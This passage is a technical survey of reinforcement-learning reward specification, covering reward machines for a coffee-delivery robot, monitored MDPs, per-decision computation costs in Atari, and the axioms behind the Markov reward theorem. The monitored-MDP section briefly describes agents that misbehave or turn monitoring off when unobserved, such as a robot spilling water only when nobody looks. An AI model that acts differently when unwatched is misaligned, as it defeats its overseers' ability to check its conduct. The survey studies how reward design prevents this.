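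On CartPole, a version of the pole-balancing task, Li's agents scored 243 on average, compared with 9 for agents trained with a constant reward of zero. The score came from the task's usual reward, which the agents never saw during training. But a designer still wrote the rule that treats shrinking errors as good, and when Li reversed the rule's sign, the top-ranked action changed in every case. The rule suits pole-balancing because a balanced pole is easy to predict. It may not suit a task in which success is less predictable than failure.

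### Coffee, then the office

Even a reward that the agent can compute may depend on something that happened long ago. Toro Icarte and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, which they represent as a grid. The robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee from a machine and taking it to an office. Its state is its position on the grid.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) works through one successful route. The robot starts at square (4, 6), goes left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), returns to (4, 6) and moves down twice to the office at (4, 4), where it gets its reward. If it had gone straight down from the start, it would have made the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but got no reward. No function r(s, a, s′) of the robot's position can give both results.

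A *reward machine* handles this by keeping a short record of progress. It has a finite set of machine states and starts in one of them. A *labelling function* turns each move on the grid into a list of events, such as "coffee" or "office", and these events determine the machine's next state and the reward. The simplest version outputs a number, while in the general version each machine state has its own reward function r(s, a, s′), which applies while the machine is in that state.

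The coffee task needs two machine states, u₀ for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "has coffee", as well as a final state that ends the task.

| Move | New position | Event | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | (3, 6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | office | final | 1 |

On the direct route, the machine is still in u₀ when the robot reaches the office, so the reward is 0. (In the version of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the building also contains decorations, and stepping on one ends the task without a reward.)

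If the agent's state is instead the pair (position, machine state), the last move from (4, 5) always earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it, so the reward is Markov again. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that the pairs form an ordinary MDP in which every policy has the same expected return as in the original task.

The robot needs the extra bit to choose its moves as well as to predict reward. With γ = 0.9, square (4, 6) has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 before the robot has coffee, assuming the route above is the quickest, and 0.9 afterwards. The best move there is left before it has coffee and down afterwards. If the robot's state included only its position and it always went left at (4, 6), it would walk back and forth to the coffee machine forever.

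Reward machines can also represent rewards that differ by degree. In a variant of the coffee task from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), strong coffee earns 2 and weak coffee earns 1, so the machine needs a separate state for each. The paper's algorithm estimates the reward machine from behaviour. It recovered the exact machine for the basic coffee task. For the variant, it made one error, a rule that stepping on a decoration turns strong coffee into weak. The error did not change the best policy, which avoids decorations anyway.

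Toro Icarte and colleagues also propose using reward machines to show the agent the code that computes its rewards. Most agents treat the reward function as a black box and have to discover rewards by trial and error, even though somebody wrote that code. With access to it, a robot that arrives at the office without coffee can work out that the same move would have earned a reward of 1 with coffee, and learn from both cases at once. This works because having coffee affects the reward but not how the robot moves. In their experiments, agents that used the reward machine's structure needed less experience to learn.

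A reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express rewards that depend on the past, as long as a finite number of categories can describe what matters about that past. For instance, it can reward a robot for every fifth cup of coffee it delivers. Rewarding the robot only when it has delivered exactly as many letters as cups would require a counter that can grow without limit, which a reward machine does not have.

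Bowling and colleagues give a formula that covers such cases too. If the designer can assign a score u to every history, the reward for a transition t after history h can be the change in score:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the empty history. But computing them may require a complete memory of the past, which no practical agent or designer has.

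Whether a reward is Markov therefore depends on the choice of state. The coffee reward is not Markov if the state is only the robot's position, but adding whether the robot has coffee makes it Markov. Every reward of the form r(h, a, o) is Markov if the state is the whole history plus the latest observation. Removing information from the state can make a Markov reward depend on the past. If the service station's agent dropped the bit that records whether a customer is present, the 50-cent charge for fast service would depend on earlier arrivals and departures. The next section covers which preferences a Markov reward can represent.

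### Rewards that the agent does not see

So far, the agent has received every reward. But an owner who scores a household robot may be out, and a sensor may cover only part of the house. A *monitored Markov decision process*, or Mon-MDP, adds a *monitor* to the usual model. The monitor is a separate process, with its own state, that determines whether the agent sees the reward. When it does not, the agent receives a blank, written ⊥, instead of a number. Monitoring may also have its own reward, typically a cost. The agent's aim is to maximise

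E[ Σₜ γᵗ (environment reward + monitor reward) ]

The sum includes every environment reward, even those the agent never sees. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The task stays the same, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. If unseen rewards didn't count, a robot could avoid a penalty for spilling water by spilling it only when nobody was looking.

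*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a grid with a button that switches monitoring on and off. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but receives a penalty at each step. The best policy is to walk to the goal with monitoring off and collect a reward that the agent never sees. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the penalty for each monitored step is 0.2, and the walk takes three steps. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 with monitoring off and 0.4 with it on.

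A blank is therefore different from a reward of 0. In early tests on a three-by-three grid, programs that recorded blanks as 0 learned to move unmonitored across squares that each carried a 10-point penalty, and requested monitoring only just before reaching the goal.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) compares three ways to handle rewards the agent doesn't see. A simulated robot looks after eight plants in a room of 100 squares. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one and loses 0.2 for watering the floor. It can ask to see its reward on any step, but loses another 0.2 each time it does. There are more than 10²¹ possible situations, so the robot uses neural networks instead of tables.

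| Treatment of blanks | What the robot learned |
|---|---|
| Count them as 0 | to ask for monitoring all the time |
| Skip them when learning | to ask for monitoring whenever it watered a plant |
| Fill them in with predicted rewards | to water well and stop asking |

The third method trains a *reward model*, a network that predicts the environment reward from the environment's state and the robot's action. The model does not use the monitor's state, so it predicts the same penalty for overwatering whether anybody is watching or not. It came close to the best possible return. The method does assume that the monitor never shows a false reward. (Reward channels that do are a subject for a later section.)

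#### When some rewards are never visible

Estimating missing rewards is harder if the agent can never observe some of them. If an optimistic agent's bonus for an action shrinks only when the agent observes the reward, the agent will forever keep trying actions whose rewards it can't observe.

Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume the worst about such rewards. In their example, going right leads to a snake and going up leads to gold bars. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never find out which. It should therefore go up, even though it will miss the treasure if it is there. This choice is *minimax-optimal*, meaning that it gives the best result under the worst rewards consistent with everything the agent can observe.

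Pessimism could also stop an agent from looking for rewards that are merely hard to see. The algorithm therefore uses some episodes to find out which rewards are visible and the rest to collect as much reward as it can. It outperformed the best earlier algorithm on 43 of 48 test problems and matched it on the other five. In one test, rewards were visible only 5% of the time even with the monitor on, and the algorithm still found the minimax-optimal policy. With advance information about how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

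Kazemipour and colleagues also prove the first limit on how long learning takes in a Mon-MDP. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that is visible at all, so halving ρ doubles the limit. They also show, in a simpler setting, that hardly any algorithm could improve on this dependence.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling take a less pessimistic approach. In one experiment, the robot could see its rewards only in the left half of the room. Nothing it could observe ruled out that plants on the right should stay dry. But the reward model treated similar plants alike, and the robot watered both halves properly. The model's average squared error was almost the same on both sides.

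They then put cacti in the right half only and set a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants. It could see that the cacti looked different, but it had no evidence that the difference mattered. The reward model's error was more than two billion times larger on the right than on the left, but only because the error on the left was close to zero.

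To fix this, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. The models gave similar rewards for familiar plants but different rewards for unfamiliar ones, so the researchers repeatedly drew ten models and improved the policy using the one that gave the lowest reward. Before this change, in a test with several new kinds of plant, the robot watered one kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs. The new policy watered that kind about a fifth as often and still watered ordinary plants.

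Neither approach can determine the hidden rewards. Assuming the worst would leave every plant in the right half dry if the possible penalty for watering were large enough, while relying on similarity kills the cacti. The designer has to decide in advance which mistake is worse for the task.

### Charging for computation

A reward can also depend on what happens inside the agent, as in the solar-panel example, where using energy to compute lowers the reward. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* tests this idea on Atari games with Compute DQN, which extends DQN, a standard program that uses a neural network to learn action values.

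Ordinary DQN makes 12 decisions per second, whatever is happening in the game. Compute DQN chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, for one, two, four or eight times the usual interval. Each decision costs a fixed amount c:

reward = game reward − (c if the agent makes a decision on this step)

If c is 0.01, holding the joystick still for eight intervals reduces the reward by 0.01 when it is one decision and by 0.08 when it is eight. This penalty depends on the agent's choice as well as on the screen, so a reward of the form r(s), with the screen as the state, could not express it. Without the penalty, the program would have no incentive to choose one long action over eight short ones that did the same thing.

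For each game, the researchers set c, the penalty for each decision, by dividing the total reward of a fully trained DQN by the number of decisions it had made. This penalty would cancel ordinary DQN's entire reward. Compute DQN learned to make an average of 3.6 decisions per second, while DQN made 3.4 times as many. Compute DQN still scored higher on 75% of the 46 games. Its largest gain was 487%, on Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, on DemonAttack.

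The higher scores are surprising, because the charge creates an incentive to sacrifice points. Both programs trained for 40 million decisions, but Compute DQN's decisions lasted longer, so its training covered more of each game. That might explain the higher scores, but the games with the largest savings were not the ones that improved most, and ordinary DQN improved little when slowed to a similar fixed rate.

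The program also learned when more frequent decisions were worthwhile. In Pong, it made more decisions just before the ball reached its paddle and fewer after it had hit the ball away. In Breakout, it made more as the ball sped up.

The researchers also varied c, the penalty for each decision, from a tenth of its usual value to ten times that value. Higher penalties led to fewer decisions in all three games. In Breakout and Asterix, the programs also scored fewer points, but in Pong the score hardly changed. The penalty thus determines how many points a decision has to be worth. The researchers based it on DQN's results, whereas the owner of a solar panel could use the actual cost of electricity.

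The penalty depends only on the number of decisions, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing time. Compute DQN is therefore not rewarded for saving computation in any other way, and it runs the same network for easy and hard decisions.

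## Which tasks a reward signal can specify

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, proposed in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues explain that if McCarthy was right, and every goal can be expressed as reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

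The phrase "goals and purposes" is too vague to prove anything about, so *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates two questions: what task a designer, Alice, has in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and what signal she can use to convey it to him. The paper treats reward as an answer only to the second question. Testing how well reward conveys a task requires a description of the task that does not mention reward.

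### Three kinds of task

"Reach the flag as quickly as possible" describes the best behaviour but does not rank the rest. In a grid that contains a flag and a fire, an agent that never leaves its starting square fails, and so does one that walks into the fire, but most designers would think the fire worse. Abel and colleagues want a description that can include such judgements, and they define three kinds of task:

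- A *set of acceptable policies* divides the deterministic policies into good ones and bad ones.
- A *policy ordering* ranks policies in as many grades as Alice likes, and can leave some pairs unranked.
- A *trajectory ordering* ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. It can express a task such as "safely reach the goal in under thirty steps, or at least get to the halfway point in under twenty".

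A reward function expresses a task if its returns, measured from the start, agree with the task's ranking of behavior. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, those policies must tie for the highest value and all others must score lower. The environment and the discount factor are fixed in advance, and the reward must be Markov. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no such reward can express.

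One small example is enough for all three. Suppose a robot visits a plant every morning and evening, and the plant needs water exactly once a day. The robot's state is only the time of day. On each visit it can water the plant (action 1) or skip it (action 2), and evening follows morning whichever it does. Let m₁ and m₂ be the rewards for watering and skipping in the morning, and e₁ and e₂ the corresponding rewards in the evening.

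| Policy | Morning | Evening | Value over one day | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | water | water | m₁ + γe₁ | no |
| π₁₂ | water | skip | m₁ + γe₂ | yes |
| π₂₁ | skip | water | m₂ + γe₁ | yes |
| π₂₂ | skip | skip | m₂ + γe₂ | no |

Adding the values in pairs gives

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = m₁ + m₂ + γ(e₁ + e₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂

If both acceptable policies earned more reward than both of the others, the left-hand side would be larger than the right, which is impossible for any choice of the four rewards. For example, if Alice gives a reward of 1 for each watering, the robot will water twice. The equation also holds if the days repeat forever, because every policy passes through the same mornings and evenings.

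The sum assumes that the robot's actions don't affect which state comes next, but Abel and colleagues state that no reward function can specify the task under any transition rule or discount factor. This follows from a standard theorem. If a policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good from every state. Any such change to π₁₂ or π₂₁ produces π₁₁ or π₂₂, so if either acceptable policy were not optimal, an unacceptable one would do at least as well. If π₁₂ and π₂₁ are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so π₁₁ and π₂₂ are optimal too.

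Another example is a robot on a grid that should "always move in the same direction". Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markov reward ranks all four above every other policy.

A reward can also fail to specify a task when policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Suppose action 2 keeps Bob in the first state forever, and Alice accepts only the policy that takes action 2 there and would take action 1 in the second state. No reward can rank this policy above the one that takes action 2 in both states, because Bob behaves the same way under either. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, observe that a designer can make any single deterministic policy optimal by giving +1 for the action it would choose and −1 for any other. This reward makes Alice's policy optimal here too, but that policy still ties with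 one she doesn't accept.

Whether a reward can specify a task also depends on how strictly it has to match the task. Suppose the plant can take water twice, so that skipping both visits is the only mistake. If the three acceptable policies must have equal value, then by the equation above the fourth must have that value too. If they only need higher values than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each watering works. With γ = 0.9, watering on both visits is worth 1.9, watering only on the first is worth 1, watering only on the second is worth 0.9, and never watering is worth 0. This looser standard lets rewards express more tasks, but this reward ranks watering twice above watering once, although Alice has no such preference.

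### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Alice does not have to search by trial and error. Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards:

V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a)

The weight ρ(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The weights can be computed for any policy once the environment is known, so only the rewards are unknown. The algorithm requires all the acceptable policies to have the same value. That value must exceed the value of every policy on their "fringe" by at least ε. The fringe consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Linear programming then finds rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, the algorithm returns those rewards.

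Checking the fringe is enough because any worse policy can be improved one state at a time, and these improvements must pass through a fringe policy before reaching an acceptable one. In the plant example, the fringe consists of π₁₁ and π₂₂. Both must score at least ε less than π₁₂ and π₂₁, but the scores of π₁₁ and π₂₂ have the same sum as those of π₁₂ and π₂₁, so ε cannot be positive.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. But a task description can be enormous, since even ten states and four actions give over a million deterministic policies to put in order. The algorithm also requires that any number can be used as a reward. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when rewards must come from a fixed, finite list, so an efficient method for that version is unlikely.

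They also ran the algorithm on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, so the problem also arises outside specially constructed cases. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact trends may be specific to these small environments.

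In another experiment, an agent learned in a grid with a flag and a fire, where 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The researchers wanted it to learn either of two extremely cautious policies, which never step towards the fire when next to it. With a reward designed by the algorithm, the agent quickly learned one of them. With the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. The comparison favours the designed reward because the algorithm was given the two policies as input.

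A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues extend their method to look for one reward function that expresses a task in several environments. They also prove that such a function may not exist, even when each environment has a suitable reward. Alice therefore needs to know which environments Bob will work in before she can be sure that her reward conveys the task.

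### The Markov reward theorem

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between outcomes, without reference to any environment. An outcome is a history or, because events can be random, a probability distribution over histories. Someone with such a goal prefers one policy to another if, from some time onwards, they always prefer the distribution of histories that the first policy produces.

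In what follows, A ≽ B means that Alice considers A at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent. The expression pA + (1 − p)B stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Bowling and colleagues begin with the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility:

- *Completeness*: A ≽ B or B ≽ A. Alice can compare any two outcomes, though she may be indifferent.
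- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Her preferences do not go round in circles.
- *Independence*: for any p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then some p gives pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

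Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these axioms exactly when a utility function u represents it and the utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes. The designer can choose the zero and the unit of u freely, as on a temperature scale.

Four axioms already give Alice a reward of sorts, the change in u after each step, but computing it may take the whole history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest transition t, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t·A be the outcome in which t happens first and A follows. The axiom requires a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 for each transition, such that for all A and B

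[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The condition is easier to read in terms of utility. Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) and rearranging gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same event t before any two futures thus multiplies the difference between their values by γ(t). Suppose a walk down a corridor has γ(t) = 0.9, and Alice values a coffee at 10 and a tea at 6. The coffee is better by 4 without the walk, and by 3.6 if she must take the walk first.

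The reward now takes one more step. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, use the empty history as B, and write r(t) for the utility of t on its own. For any history h that follows t, the equation becomes

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual recursion for the return, except that the discount can vary from one transition to the next. The *Markov reward theorem* states that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some r and γ represent it in this form. The revised paper comes with a version in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

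The variable discount lets one formula cover several objectives. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, a constant 1 gives total or average reward, and a value of 0 ends an episode. The preference determines both the discount and the rewards, apart from the rewards' scale, so Alice cannot choose the discount for convenience. Doubling every reward leaves the preference the same, but adding 1 to every reward can change it, because longer histories then gain more total reward.

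Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that extracts r and γ from Alice's preferences. It uses break-even gambles to measure the utility of each transition happening once and happening twice in a row. If one coffee has a utility of 10 and two in a row have a utility of 19, then r = 10 and γ = 19/10 − 1 = 0.9.

### How the theorem handles the counterexamples

The two tasks from Abel and colleagues are inexpressible for different reasons. Two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues base preferences between policies on histories, so Alice can't prefer one of these policies to the other, and her demand is not a goal by their definition.

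The plant task violates the fifth axiom. If the robot watered in the morning, Alice wants it to skip watering in the evening, so skipping must have the higher utility as a continuation. If it skipped in the morning, watering must have the higher utility. But because γ(t) is never negative, putting an event before two futures can shrink or remove the difference between their utilities, not reverse it.

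Watering a plant once a day seems a proper goal, but a reward can't express it if each transition is described only by the time of day and the action. If the description also includes whether the plant has already been watered that day, a reward of 1 for the first watering and −1 for the second expresses the task. The coffee task needed the same kind of extra information.

### Earlier versions of the theorem

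Silviu Pitis had applied the axioms of expected utility to reinforcement learning in 2019. He compared pairs of a state and a policy instead of histories. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) restates his main result as

V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) E[V(s′, Π)]

Here aΠ means taking action a and then following the plan Π. Besides the expected-utility axioms, this version assumes *dynamic consistency*, which requires Alice's later preferences to agree with her earlier ones. Pitis concluded that a fixed discount factor cannot represent every preference one might consider rational. The 2026 paper builds on this relation to give axioms for agents that deliberately choose some of their actions at random.

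Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar formula with only one extra axiom, *memorylessness*. It states that a shared past does not affect a comparison of futures:

τ·L ≽ τ·M if and only if L ≽ M

The result is u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), where the multiplier m(t) can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can also be any positive number. Their version limits γ(t) to at most 1, which rules out events that make everything afterwards matter more.

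Undiscounted sums of reward require a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which makes every multiplier 1. An even stronger axiom covers tasks in which only the result counts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples, unlike gymnastics or diving, where judges score the performance. When only the result counts, the utility of any route from state s to state s′ is φ(s′) − φ(s), where φ gives each state a score.

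### More than one objective

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton, went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that maximising reward is sufficient to explain intelligence, including perception, language and social skills. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that a single-number reward cannot do this. They accept that it may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn to imitate, but argue that it is not enough for a squirrel, which has to find food, avoid pain and reproduce, because these aims conflict.

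Silver and colleagues wrote that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues replied that weighted sums cannot select every reasonable compromise. Suppose a taxi has three policies, scoring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. With weights w and 1 − w, the third policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. No weights favour the third policy, although a passenger who judges a ride by its worse feature would choose it.

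But a weighted sum is only one way to combine two scores into one number. If Alice's utility is the smaller of the two scores at the end of the ride, the policies are worth 0, 0 and 4, and her preference satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. No weighted sum of separate rewards for speed and comfort can express this preference, but a scalar Markov reward can if the state includes both running totals.

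Strict priorities are a more serious difficulty. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a designer for whom any chance of disaster, however small, is worse than any safe outcome. She prefers arriving on time to arriving late, and arriving late to crashing. But no gamble between arriving on time and crashing is exactly as good to her as arriving late, because the gamble is worse if it carries any risk of a crash and better only if it carries none. Her preferences violate continuity, so no scalar utility can represent them.

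Hausner showed in the 1950s that, without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers to compare in order, as in a dictionary. Shakerinava and colleagues extend his result to sequences of events:

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

The reward r(e) is now a list, and the discount Γ(e) is a matrix. When there is a single kind of disaster, the list needs only two numbers. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe and uses expected reward only to break ties.

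A large penalty can approximate a strict priority on avoiding crashes with a single number. If arriving on time is worth 1, arriving late 0 and crashing −1,000,000, the agent will still accept an added crash risk of less than about one in a million to arrive on time. In a finite environment, some penalty is large enough to rank all deterministic policies correctly, because there is a smallest nonzero difference in crash risk between them. But the designer has to know how small that difference is, and it varies between environments.

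Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards let an agent adapt quickly. An agent that has learned about speed and comfort separately can adjust when a passenger's priorities change, whereas one that received only a combined score has to learn again. This is a good reason to keep the rewards separate during learning, but it doesn't change which goals a single-number reward can specify.

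Their evidence from biology is less decisive. They argue that hunger and pain cannot share one signal because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, also criticise the reward hypothesis but do not accept that having many drives is enough to refute it. A fixed formula can combine the drives into one number, and the state can record how urgent each drive is.

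### Constraints

Engineers often want as much as possible of one thing while keeping another within a limit. A *constrained MDP* maximises one expected total subject to limits on others. Bowling and colleagues show that such a goal can violate independence, using an environment where the agent chooses between two actions, L and R, twice. Suppose the agent is a taxi, with numbers chosen for illustration. L drives a passenger, which earns 5 and uses one unit of charge. R recharges the taxi, which earns nothing and adds one unit. The owner wants the highest expected earnings, provided the expected change in charge is not negative.

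Let A be an equal chance of RL and RR, let B be LL for certain, and let C be RR for certain.

| Plan | Expected earnings | Expected change in charge | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | +1 | yes |
| B | 10 | −2 | no |
| half A, half C | 1.25 | +1.5 | yes |
| half B, half C | 5 | 0 | yes |

The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When A and B are each mixed with C in the same way, both mixtures are within the limit and the one containing B earns more, so the owner's preference reverses.

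The owner's preferences also violate continuity. The owner prefers RL to RR because it earns more, and prefers RR to LL because LL breaks the limit. Any gamble between RL and LL also breaks the limit, so none is exactly as good as RR.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always count as goals in their sense. In the taxi example, the preference reverses because the limit applies to an average, so a day of recharging can offset a day of using too much charge. If the taxi had to end every day with enough charge, LL would fail whatever happened on other days, and the preference would not reverse. A finite penalty for each failure would then satisfy all four of the original axioms.

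A designer can still want to limit an average, such as a factory's average emissions. Such limits can also require randomness. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food within a fixed limit on risk. Suppose foraging yields 1 unit of food with a 2% risk of death, and the limit is 1%. The best policy is to forage half the time. A penalty of 50 for death makes foraging and staying at home equally good, since 1 − 50 × 0.02 = 0. Foraging half the time is then optimal, but so is foraging always or never. No fixed reward makes foraging half the time better than both always foraging and never foraging.

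### Risk

Attitudes to risk are often given as another example of what reward cannot express, but some of them fit the theorem. Suppose Alice's utility for a total of G dollars is 1 − e^(−G), so that each extra dollar matters less than the last. If the first step earns g and the rest of the history has utility u(h), then

u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−g)) + e^(−g)u(h)

This has the required form, with r(t) = 1 − e^(−g) and γ(t) = e^(−g), as long as no step loses money. Earning a dollar gives a reward of 0.63 and multiplies the weight of all later rewards by 0.37. A loss would make γ(t) greater than 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow.

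Penalising variance is different because adding to the state solves only part of the problem. In the earlier example, the best policy depended on a random first reward, which Bowling and colleagues trace to a breach of their fifth axiom. Recording that reward in the state recovers the best policy, but the full ranking also breaks independence, which requires two options to keep their order when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. With a penalty of 3 times the variance, a certain 1 beats a certain 0. If each is mixed equally with 0, the first has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 and loses to the second, which is still a certain 0.

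People's choices also violate the independence axiom. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the guaranteed $1 million to prefer the 11% chance as well. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite the paradox as a reason to question the axiom. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence of human irrationality in general by distinguishing how people behave from the goals they hold. That response would not convince someone who stands by both choices after seeing how they are related.

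### Values that cannot be compared

Completeness requires that, for every pair of outcomes, Alice either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt that she always does, and ask how she would measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass.

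Indifference means judging two options exactly equal, so Alice cannot satisfy the completeness axiom just by declaring herself indifferent. If the walk and the breakfast were exactly equal to her, adding a free coffee to the breakfast should make her choose the breakfast. If she still cannot choose, she was not indifferent. The economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom in 1962.

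A designer whose preferences have such gaps can still use reward. The policy orderings of Abel and colleagues may leave some pairs unranked, and a reward function expresses such an ordering if it agrees with the pairs that Alice did rank. But the reward function also gives every policy a value, so where Alice had no view, Bob will treat one policy as better or the two as equal. This may not matter for walks and breakfasts. It matters more when the gap is between values such as justice and mercy, because by choosing the numbers Alice then settles a question she had left open.

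### Evolution without a final objective

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution produces adaptive behaviour without any overall ranking. Organisms do not all compete on one scale, since many escape competition by finding new niches. There is no fact about whether grass is a better solution than a grasshopper. An organism only has to survive long enough to reproduce. They conclude that the evolutionary process violates completeness, so no scalar reward can represent it.

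The argument about niches is more persuasive than the one about survival. A pass-or-fail test satisfies completeness because every outcome falls into one of two classes, and outcomes in the same class rank as equal. A reward of 1 for surviving and 0 for dying would express that test. Any violation of completeness has to come from the claim that grass and grasshoppers cannot be compared at all, even as equals.

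Hamidi and Deacon dispute the idea that all adaptive behaviour must involve a fixed objective. They say they are not disputing the reward hypothesis on its own terms. Evolution, as an open-ended process, counts against Sutton's hypothesis only if it has a "goal or purpose", and many biologists would say it has none. The argument is stronger for programs meant to keep inventing new problems for themselves, because their engineers may have no ranking of outcomes to give them.

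### Rewards as a notation

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to a language. Linguists distinguish the form of a sentence from its meaning, so "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but mean the same. Abel and Ho treat a reward function as form, and the preference between policies that it produces as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward in the function leaves the meaning unchanged.

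The comparison helps to separate two ways of judging a notation. One is how many preferences it can express, and the other is how easy it is to work with. Markov rewards leave out some preferences, but they allow the efficient step-by-step calculations of the Bellman equation. Abel and Ho list alternatives, including strict priorities, constraints and formulas of temporal logic, which can describe requirements such as "coffee before the office". Most of these can express preferences that Markov rewards cannot. (Abel and Ho also restate the 2021 result as if every finite environment had an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. The original theorem only shows that some do. With a single state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest always works.)

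Another option is to keep the rewards and change how they combine. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, replace the discounted sum with other rules, such as the largest reward, the smallest or the average. If one plan gives rewards of 2, 2 and 2 and another gives 0, 0 and 5, the steady plan has the higher sum and the higher minimum, but the other has the higher maximum. A chemist looking for one effective drug may care only about the maximum. Tang and colleagues show that many of these rules have their own version of the Bellman equation. For the discounted maximum, the recursion is

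max(r₁, γ × the discounted maximum of the later rewards)

Computing an average requires tracking two running numbers, the count and the sum. Researchers adapted several standard learning algorithms to these rules and tested them on control tasks and on managing an investment portfolio.

The Markov reward theorem does not cover an objective that takes the maximum reward instead of the sum. Without discounting, if the first reward is 5, later maxima of 2 and 4 are equally good, which would require γ(t) = 0. But later maxima of 6 and 8 still differ by 2, which would require the same γ(t) to be 1.

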